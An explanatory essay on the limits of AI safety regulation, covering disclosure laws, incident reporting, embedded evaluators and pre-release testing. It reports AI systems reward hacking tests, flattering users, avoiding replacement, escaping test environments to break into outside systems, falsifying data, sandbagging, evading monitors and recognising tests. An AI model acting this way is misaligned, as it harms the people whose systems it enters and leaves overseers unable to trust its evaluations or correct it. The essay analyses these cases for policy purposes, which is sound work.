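# What regulation can and cannot achieve for AI safety, from transparency rules to compute limits and international pauses

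## What would it mean for regulation to achieve an AI safety goal?

AI regulation consists of the laws, agency rules and international agreements through which governments try to control how companies build AI systems and how people use them. It has grown quickly. The European Union enacted its AI Act in 2024, and American state legislators introduced some 370 AI-related measures in the first half of 2026, according to Koonin's *Regulating AI Development* (2026). Many of these measures deal with familiar worries such as biased hiring software. Others aim at AI safety in the narrower sense of preventing severe harm from the most capable systems, including harm that their developers neither intend nor foresee.

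A company can do everything a safety statute requires and still release a dangerous model, because the statute governs the company's conduct and the danger comes from the model's behaviour.

### How developers make a model

A modern AI model is a very large network of numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, divides training into two stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by rewarding outputs they want and penalising outputs they do not.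 Running the finished model is called inference, and it happens each time someone uses the model. Recent models often work through a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, so inference now takes much more computing than it did.

"Compute" means this computing work, and also the stock of chips that can do it. The unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. For example, *Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) quotes a clause of the EU's AI Act that presumes a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need about 800 years to perform that many, and ten thousand such chips would need about a month. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at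 a given time, so last year's frontier model may be ordinary today.

### Alignment, misuse, accident and loss of control

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is monitoring it. This is hard because developers can only reward outputs that look right during training, so a model may learn behavior that earns the reward without serving its purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with contributors from 13 countries, explains that a chatbot trained to say things users approve of can learn to pander to their opinions. It also cites a model that found weaknesses in how its programming work was scored, wrote "let's hack", and produced code that passed the tests without solving the problem.

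AI can lead to harm in several ways, and alignment affects each differently. Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose with an AI system's help. Anthropic has reported that attackers used its Claude model for a largely automated set of cyberattacks in 2025. An accident is a failure that nobody wanted. According to Casper and Mindermann, OpenAI's tests in April 2025 failed to catch excessive flattery in GPT-4o, which then affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm.

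Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. This might happen because the systems undermine the controls or because people gradually hand control over. In July 2026, Casper and Mindermann judged that existing AI systems were not capable enough for this, though they cited experiments in which models used the limited abilities they had, for instance to avoid being replaced.

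Bengio and colleagues classify both accidents and loss of control as malfunctions, but a regulator has reason to treat them separately. Ordinary accidents leave victims and records, so an agency can learn from them and tighten its rules. A rule against loss of control may have to work before the first clear case occurs. Measures against misuse are also different, since screening customers can stop a would-be attacker but does nothing about a model that evades its developer's oversight.

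### Regulating use and regulating development

Koonin, a former US under secretary for science now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, distinguishes two projects that people conflate when they speak of regulating AI. The first is regulating its use within a country, in hiring, lending, medical diagnosis, policing or self-driving cars. Koonin considers this feasible and notes that it is already under way. A state can find, inspect and fine a hospital or lender. The second project is regulating development, meaning the research and large training runs that produce more capable models. Development happens in many countries, so no single jurisdiction can decide what capabilities exist in the world. Koonin objects that advocates point to the feasibility of use rules to make development rules look workable.

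The distinction is sound, but Koonin draws it too sharply. The paper describes dozens of nations and hundreds of institutions as pursuing frontier development, but it also notes that a small number of private companies dominate the building of frontier models. Governments with power over those companies can regulate much of frontier development through domestic law, but they cannot bind developers elsewhere. Any safety benefit that depends on everyone holding back therefore needs an agreement between states.

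Proposals for safety regulation pursue five main goals, which run from the modest to the very ambitious:

- knowing what developers do, through duties to disclose and report;
- keeping dangerous models out of use, through tests or approval before release;
- blocking dangerous inputs and users, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, checking customers or filtering training data;
- limiting training, usually by limiting compute;
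- halting training internationally, through a pause under which existing models stay in use but nobody trains more capable ones.

A single state can start on most of these alone, but a pause requires rivals to agree, and a limit on training is much less useful if rivals ignore it.

### Four tests for a rule

Whatever the goal, the same four questions apply to a rule that is supposed to serve it.

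1. Can legislators say precisely what the rule forbids or requires?
2. Can anyone observe a breach?
3. Can a government answer the breach in time?
4. Does compliance produce the safety result wanted?

Precision matters because companies must know in advance what to do and courts must know afterwards whether they did it. "Train no model with more than a stated number of FLOP" is precise in a way that "Release no unsafe model" is not. Some scholars doubt that precise technical limits suit AI. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) call fixed regulatory guardrails unrealistic for AI because the technology is too heterogeneous, as the Society for Risk Analysis explains in *The Future of AI Regulation* (2025). They prefer management-based regulation, which requires a firm to manage its own risks but gives it latitude over how. Such a rule can be precise about the firm's procedures,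 but it doesn't specify how the model must behave.

Verification means establishing whether a party is keeping a rule without having to trust it. Some breaches are public by nature, but others leave little trace outside a company's own records. In 2024, Reuel and colleagues found that regulators had no method for confirming whether a developer was training a large model.

Enforcement means stopping, reversing or punishing a breach, and it has to happen soon enough to serve the safety goal. A fine imposed a year late may still deter sloppy paperwork, but it cannot undo the release of an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights and no authority can recall the copies.

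The question about results is the hardest to answer in advance. Answering it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the rule, and the data for that seldom exist when legislators have to vote. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". If legislators act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

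A duty to publish a safety plan shows how a rule can do well on the first three questions and badly on the last. Suppose a law requires every developer of a frontier model to post a document before release describing how it tests for listed dangers and what it will do if it finds one. Legislators can specify the required headings and the deadline exactly. Anyone can check online whether the document is there. If it is missing, a regulator can fine the company for each day of delay, and the delay does little harm in the meantime.

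If the purpose of the law is to prevent the release of a misaligned model, a company can comply without achieving it. The company might write an honest plan, run every test in it, and release a model that behaved well only because it could recognise the tests. Or it might rewrite the plan once the plan becomes too restrictive. Casper and Mindermann note that some AI companies have revised their safety frameworks after crossing earlier risk thresholds or when regulations took effect. Koonin, who favours documentation duties, warns in a footnote that they can become "compliance theater". Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, which measures how far the practice has spread but not whether the models are safer.

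Whether the rule succeeds depends on the goal. If the government mainly wants to know what developers do, an accurate plan directly provides some of that information. Legislators could also require companies to follow their plans, which would tie the rule more closely to safety. But most breaches would happen inside the company, where outsiders have trouble seeing them.

### Why no law can order an aligned model

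A legislature that required developers to build aligned models, rather than to follow plans and procedures, would first have to define "aligned". Casper and Mindermann report that researchers use many definitions of alignment, some of them incompatible. A common one requires an AI's goals, values and behaviour to be consistent with what its creators or operators intend. Yet scientists largely do not know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's frontier systems have, so in practice researchers work on behaviour alone. People also disagree about how AI systems ought to behave. Casper and Mindermann call that disagreement fundamentally unsolvable, though procedures such as voting can produce an answer that most people accept.

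Even if legislators chose a definition of alignment, a requirement based on it would need an accepted measurement, just as a speed limit needs a speedometer. At present, testers can only search for bad behaviour. The worst behaviour they find gives a lower bound on how badly a model can behave, but finding none gives no firm upper bound. One large competition produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in commercial use. Casper and Mindermann conclude that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

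Part of the difficulty is statistical. If a tester runs *n* independent trials and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the rate could still be about three in 10,000. At that rate, a system that handles 100 million requests a day would fail about 30,000 times a day. Even this weak guarantee holds only if the trials resemble real use and the model behaves the same way in both.

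Test awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, undermines that assumption. When the outside evaluator Apollo Research examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model's output mentioned the likelihood of a test so often that Apollo concluded its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of alignment. Running more trials of the same kind would not have made the evidence reliable.

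Makers of jet engines and nuclear reactors can put numerical bounds on the chance of certain failures, and some researchers hope to do something similar for AI. Casper and Mindermann write that these techniques cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave with current models and methods. Developers have also begun to look inside models for signs of deception, using mechanistic interpretability, but it is unclear how much this adds to simpler tests.

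Legislators have responded by regulating developers' efforts. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Reuel and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that tools did not exist for many risks, and that nobody knew how far to trust the ones that did. Researchers have built many more tests since, but Casper and Mindermann still described AI auditing as immature in 2026. A duty to use state-of-the-art tools is therefore limited by how good those tools are.

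A liability law could leave alignment undefined and make developers pay for whatever harm their models cause. This would be more useful against accidents, where a court can identify a victim and order compensation, than against loss of control, where the harm might be irreversible. In that case, the threat of a lawsuit would protect people only if it changed the developer's conduct beforehand, and the developer would lack a reliable measure of alignment, just as the regulator does.

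Regulation can still do a good deal. Casper and Mindermann believe that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and they call for stronger incentives and accountability so that developers adopt these methods. A law can require companies to use a method that works, but if researchers have no such method, it can only require companies to try to achieve the safety goal.

### Stanford's "regulatory alignment problem"

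A group of lawyers and computer scientists at Stanford made a general version of this argument early on. Their policy brief for Stanford HAI, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), warned that hurried proposals "may distract, fail, or backfire". The full article, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), examines four common proposals: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. It compares regulation to AI alignment. AI developers want one thing, give the system an objective that stands in for it, and get behaviour that serves neither. Legislators likewise start from a value, write a regulatory objective, and get whatever behaviour companies adopt to comply. Guha and colleagues call a failure at any of these steps "regulatory mismatch".

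One of their examples is differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to data so that outsiders cannot learn much about any one person. The strength of the protection depends on the technique's parameters, chiefly epsilon. In the basic version, adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any output by at most a factor of *e* raised to the power epsilon. With epsilon at 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, so an observer learns almost nothing about that person. With epsilon at 10, it is about 22,000, and the guarantee is practically worthless. A law that required differential privacy without fixing the parameters would let a company comply at either setting.

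Another example comes from employment. American regulators see a warning sign of discrimination when an employer selects a protected group at less than 80% of the majority group's rate. Companies often program their software to meet that ratio by discarding data that correlate strongly with race or sex. Guha and colleagues object that the discarded data may include the best predictor of job performance, in which case the software meets the ratio but judges individuals less accurately.

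In 2024, Guha and colleagues doubted that restricting large language models would do much to reduce the danger of biological weapons, partly because browsing Wikipedia gave pointers similar to those that had alarmed people when chatbots supplied them. Models have since improved a great deal. Casper and Mindermann cite research in which frontier models surpassed PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology laboratory protocols, and several developers say they can no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse. Guha and colleagues were right to ask how much a restriction reduces the danger, given the other routes open to an attacker, but the answer now favours restriction more than it did when they wrote.

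Guha and colleagues point out that two sensible goals can conflict, which the four tests can miss because they consider one goal at a time. When the US government told its agencies to assess racial disparities in their programmes, 21 of 25 reported data problems, partly because privacy law restricts the collection of personal data. Similarly, safeguards meant to slow AI development conflict with a government's aim of having its companies win an international AI race.

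They also ask whether a government has the staff to carry out what it enacts, and note that fewer than one in a hundred new AI PhDs entered public service in 2022. The article focuses on the United States and doesn't address political feasibility, so it offers little guidance on agreements between rival states. It advises American policymakers to start by gathering information, through mandatory reports of harmful incidents and oversight of outside audits. According to the Stanford HAI brief, misaligned regulation is almost assured without good information about risks and performance.

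## What can transparency rules do for alignment?

Legislators have mostly started with transparency rules. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. The EU's AI Act already imposes disclosure duties on developers of general-purpose models. These laws make developers disclose information in the hope that somebody will use it, but none of them requires a model to be aligned.

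### What developers must disclose

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and review it every year. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, the framework must cover internal governance, independent assessments, protection of unreleased weights and responses to incidents. Before releasing a new frontier model, every developer covered by the law must also publish a report on the model's capabilities, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must include the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments in this report.

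Developers must report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The statute's reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, gives them 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use only internally.

The definition of a reportable incident is narrow. Loss of control of a model or unauthorised access to its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The remaining category is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater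 catastrophic risk. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, but New York's deadline for reporting incidents is shorter. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the governor's memo, which gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has occurred. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

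Under EU law, more of the information goes to the regulator and less to the public. Every developer of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content, keep technical documentation for the EU's AI Office and provide information to businesses that build on the model. Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days for these reports, depending on the harm.

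In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a federal counterpart in the U.S. House, a bill called the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It has the same 10²⁶ threshold and similar publication duties, but it treats loss of control as reportable even if nobody is hurt. It would also require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow their own frameworks.

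| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining that it occurred | Without undue delay | 72 hours from having facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
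| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation per day |

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that no federal statute had overridden the state acts by November 29, 2026. A December 2025 executive order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement that would treat some of them as implicitly preempted. Neither measure repeals a state law. Political pressure has worked better against bills that had not passed. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a similar Utah bill died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable".

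The FRONTIER Act could change this. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53 and RAISE among the laws the bill targets. In November, Trahan released a revised outline that would let more protective state laws survive, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the full text was still unavailable. The bill lapses unless Congress passes it before the new Congress convenes in January 2027.

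### From a recorded fact to a changed model

Disclosure can improve alignment only if someone notices and records what a model did, and the company reports it. The report must then reach a person able to judge what it means, and someone with power over the model's training must act on that judgment. OpenAI's recent incidents show how each of these steps can fail.

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) took unauthorised actions. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the cases dated from May or June and that the company typically took months to find or disclose them. In one case, an internal model got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. An AI grader did not consistently flag the behaviour and marked some of the resulting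 answers correct.

OpenAI also missed its most serious known incident. During an evaluation, its agents escaped a closed test environment and broke into several outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI learned of the attack weeks later from Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026).

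The American reporting deadlines all start when the developer discovers an incident, concludes that one occurred, or has reason to believe one did. A company that monitors its agents poorly will therefore have fewer incidents to report. A reporting duty without a monitoring duty may even discourage companies from looking for incidents.

A company may also know about an incident and not disclose it. In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki and that OpenAI officials had known but chosen not to make it public. OpenAI said the episode did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. Two weeks later, the company adopted a new reporting policy. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour,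 vows transparency* (2026) describes it as covering unauthorised actions and escapes from oversight at every stage of development, even if they harm nobody. The policy is far broader than SB 53's definition, but OpenAI can narrow it at any time.

Even a candid list of incidents is hard to interpret. OpenAI cautioned that its reports describe individual cases and are not evidence of how often misalignment happens. Its retrospective review covered billions of agent runs, but dividing the 19 cases by that total would not give a useful failure rate, because the company selected the cases and nobody knows how many the review missed. In California, outside researchers will not see the incident reports, because the statute exempts those reports from public-records law. The state will publish anonymised totals once a year, starting in January 2027. The exemption keeps trade secrets and unrepaired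 security holes private, but it also keeps the details from people who might recognise a fault in the training.

Disclosure could do most for alignment when it helps developers fix how they train models. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio argues that OpenAI's agents probably learned to cheat because automated graders failed to spot successful cheating and rewarded it. If he is right, a report that a grader missed a break-in shows the developer what to fix, and other developers can check their own graders for the same weakness. OpenAI said publicly that it had improved its alignment grading, extended its monitoring and blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation. Blocking the internet only contains a model, whereas better grading might change what it tries to do. But grader models can also misbehave. On October 6, one of OpenAI's tried to upload fraudulent reports about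 an evaluation.

OpenAI made these changes voluntarily. SB 53 lets California's attorney general seek penalties, but it doesn't let anyone order a developer to retrain a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use for up to 90 days after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and could renew the suspension after a new finding. Most of OpenAI's 19 cases would fall far short of that standard.

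### Would a reporting deadline have helped Australia?

In September 2026, the Australian government learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events with unusual precision from nearly 100 pages of official emails and text messages that were later tabled in parliament.

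The agent, which was researching medical spending, entered the portal on June 19. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12. On September 10, the company emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the message almost 36 hours later, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent. The total delay was about 92 days: 54 before OpenAI is known to have recorded the breach, 29 more before it told the agency, and nine inside the government.

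Australia already requires firms to disclose some intrusions into their systems within 72 hours, and TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) reported that new rules for AI companies might follow that model. A 72-hour deadline running from August 12 would have brought the email forward by 26 days. It would not have shortened the 54 days before August 12, though better monitoring might have, and it could not have prevented the break-in.

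The American rules would probably have helped the Australian government even less. SB 53 was in force, but nobody was injured, so the breach does not seem to qualify as a loss-of-control incident. If it had qualified, OpenAI would have had to report it to California's emergency office by August 27. The FRONTIER Act does not define "loss of control", and lawyers could argue about whether it covers an agent that evades a website's blocks. If it does, OpenAI would have had to tell the US Commerce Department by August 15 and could have faced a penalty of up to $26 million for waiting until September 10. But the bill's reporting section lets state attorneys general receive incident reports and makes no provision for a foreign government whose system an agent has entered. The EU's rules cover serious incidents, such as deaths or the disruption of critical infrastructure, and Australian ministers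 called this incident's effects minor.

A duty to notify the victim would have helped Australia most directly, but a duty to monitor agents during training and testing would have mattered more for the wider set of 19 cases. If OpenAI had caught the May and June cases as they happened, it would have had a warning before it learned of the Hugging Face attack in July and might have cut its models off from the live internet sooner.

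Australia now plans to mandate such reports. OpenAI and Anthropic both told its parliament that they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that reporting was currently voluntary, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government also accepted a recommendation to consider criminal penalties. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* adds that companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties. That might offset the incentive not to look for incidents, if the protection is generous enough to make finding one worthwhile.

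### Do organisations comply with disclosure duties?

There is little direct evidence on AI developers yet. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge the law. California's first annual summary will cover the incidents the state has reviewed, so it cannot show how many went unreported.

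Older disclosure rules give some reason for caution. Federal auditors examined 165 data breaches that Services Australia had reported to the privacy regulator between 2018–19 and 2024–25. According to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*, the agency reported 117 of them, or 71%, at least 50 days after becoming aware of the incident. An internal audit also found that it was missing a 30-day statutory deadline for assessing breaches. A public agency handling stolen passwords differs from an AI company, but its record suggests that a statutory deadline alone will not produce prompt reports.

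### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with ongoing access to an AI company, similar to an employee's. The evaluator could find an incident before the company decides whether to report it, and study the training that led to it. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

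Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. The choice drew attention because the two companies already run a joint business group, and a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. It has also given six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, the same level of access as employees. One security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

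OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Apollo's assignment addresses alignment more directly than anything in the disclosure statutes. A team of six will spend four months examining whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers, whether strong tests can provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it. For the first stage, OpenAI is providing training checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in training), relevant training data and records of flagged behaviour.

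The terms still leave OpenAI considerable control. It may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

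Other researchers agree. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, noted that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the organisations seem free to talk to employees. If employees without prior approval approach Apollo's team, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). That is a fair point about a pilot, but assessors who rely on records and staff that the company has approved may never learn which questions to ask.

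The FRONTIER Act would replace some of these negotiated terms with legal duties. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verification organisation and give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems on request. The organisation would send its reports to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months, and would have to describe any material limits on its access. Under the bill, these organisations would also judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Better access would help them do this, but there is no accepted way to measure either the benefits or the risk.

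### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in the autumn of 2026. The signers "believe each company should implement" four layers of controls and audits, wording that a company could not clearly breach. Some coverage overstated this by describing the companies as committing themselves to independent auditors.

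Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, written by a former official who negotiated national-security agreements with companies, points out that the pact uses the word "will" only where the companies promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", but it has no legal force, so a company that signed it and never admitted an outside auditor would break no law.

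The accord may still have had some influence, because OpenAI presented its November agreements as a way of honouring it. But thezvi notes that OpenAI did so without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge from September. A vague joint commitment can give a company an easier standard to meet than the one it set for itself.

### Do published plans become paperwork?

The wording of these laws partly supports Koonin's worry about "compliance theater". Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer that weakens its safety framework would have 30 days to publish a justification. Its auditor would then check whether it had "substantially complied" with the framework, including any weakened parts. California's law does not even require an outside audit, although an earlier bill by Wiener included that requirement.

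Supporters can reply that a published plan creates a record that other people, most clearly employees, can use. ZwillGen explains that SB 53 forbids developers from silencing covered staff who reasonably believe that the company endangers public health or safety or has violated the law. An engineer who sees the company skip a promised test can therefore point to a broken public commitment, where before there might have been only a difference of professional opinion. Prosecutors can use the record too, because a large developer that departs from its own framework risks a penalty.

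Legislators can also build on earlier transparency laws and on what companies disclose. New York amended its act to match California's, and the FRONTIER Act adds audits to much the same duties. In Australia, a company's belated disclosure led within months to plans for a regulator.

The reply is strongest when the plan contains definite promises, but penalties for breaking a plan give companies a reason to make fewer. The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent this by having the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment and review them every year. Officials could easily specify how quickly a company must investigate an incident or who must approve a release, but it would be much harder to specify what evidence of alignment a company must produce. Some models can recognise the tests that would supply that evidence.

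## Can testing and approval keep misaligned models out of use?

A release rule requires a developer to satisfy an outside authority before putting a model into use. The rule needs a test, a pass mark, an authority that can refuse approval, and monitoring after release to catch what the test missed. Drug regulators have worked this way for decades. In June 2026, Amodei endorsed a similar system for AI, in which the government could block unsafe releases.

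Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) report in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that every AI service open to the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before launch. Developers had filed more than 700 models by the end of 2025. They conclude that review before release can coexist with a fast-moving industry, and the Chinese record supports this. That record is weak evidence about alignment, though, because the number of filings doesn't measure how the approved models behave.

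### Tests of what a model can do

Capability tests measure what a model can do, and alignment tests measure what it tends to do when it has a choice. Capability tests are more dependable, at least when the model succeeds.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, reports a test of 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Astra earned credit for a question only if it picked every true statement and no false ones. Thirty-six virologists had averaged 22%, and OpenAI set its warning mark at 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra scored 56%, which is too high to be luck.

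The hacking results were even stronger. Astra got full marks on a benchmark of 41 known flaws in the V8 JavaScript engine. OpenAI suspected that some of these flaws were in Astra's training data, so it built a second version of the benchmark from flaws disclosed after the data's cutoff date. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability.

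A low score proves less than a high one, because a model may refuse questions it could answer. Astra scored 63% on a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, below the 80% threshold. But it had refused many questions, and its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct, so whether it crossed the threshold depended on how OpenAI scored refusals. The thresholds also rest on judgment. For its newest biology tests, OpenAI wrote that setting a threshold was difficult and that it had relied mainly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

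Outside evaluators face similar choices. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators detected and treated the model's cheating. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post before it appeared. A legislator would want to change that arrangement before giving such a report legal weight.

A model might also score low on tests on purpose. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform and hide that it was doing so, and OpenAI's monitors missed most of the deliberate failures. The company concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that did this without being told to, though it has no evidence that Astra does.

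### The evidence on Astra's alignment

Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's own alignment tests. In one, the models worked on extremely hard hacking problems with a forbidden shortcut planted nearby. At maximum effort, Sol attacked the shortcut in 55% of runs and Astra never did. In another, the models ran into an access barrier during office work. Sol looked for a way round it 64% of the time, compared with 19% for Astra.

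OpenAI also tried to make a test that looked like ordinary work. It took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation unchanged up to the last turn, and had both models continue from there while another model simulated the responses of the software tools. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. The simulation was fairly realistic. When a judge model had to pick the genuine record, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, while random guessing would give 50%.

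These comparisons rank the two models but don't establish that either is good enough to release. The card's alignment chapter, unlike its biology chapter, sets no numerical threshold for release.

Apollo Research, which had been unable to judge Claude Opus 4.6, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But at the second-highest effort setting, Astra's written reasoning included references to being under evaluation in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Given these references and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

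OpenAI published that conclusion and released the model, first to some organisations and then, over the following days, to paying subscribers. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, called the model "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Six days later, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

OpenAI's best reply to Apollo comes from the coding simulation. Astra's reasoning mentioned a test in 9.6% of those runs, far less often than in Apollo's scenarios. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had said it suspected a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is real evidence of improvement, but the filter removes only suspicions that a model writes down, and Astra has much more control over what it writes than Sol. When told to follow an arbitrary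 constraint in its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra succeeded 61% of the time on passages of moderate length, compared with 16% for Sol. A LessWrong critique, *GPT-6 Astra*, argues that several of the card's claims go beyond its evidence, including the claim that Astra cannot hide reasoning inside unrelated text.

Monitoring is supposed to make up for weak tests. OpenAI now monitors all external use in which Astra operates software tools, which takes significant computing power. Monitors with access to Astra's actions as well as its reasoning performed well in several tests, but OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less informative than Sol's and that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when instructed to. Monitoring therefore became less reliable for the same model whose tests were hardest to interpret. OpenAI wrote that there is "no substitute" for the model's underlying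 alignment.

### Why test awareness weakens a pass more than a fail

Suppose 20 of 100 candidate models would misbehave when nobody was watching. If a test catches 18 of those 20 and passes all of the other 80, then 82 models pass, and two of them, or about 2%, would misbehave.

If half of the bad models recognise the test and behave well until it is over, the test catches only nine, so 11 of the 91 models that pass are bad, or 12%. If all the bad models recognise the test, every model passes and the regulator learns nothing. Any model that fails is still certain to be bad.

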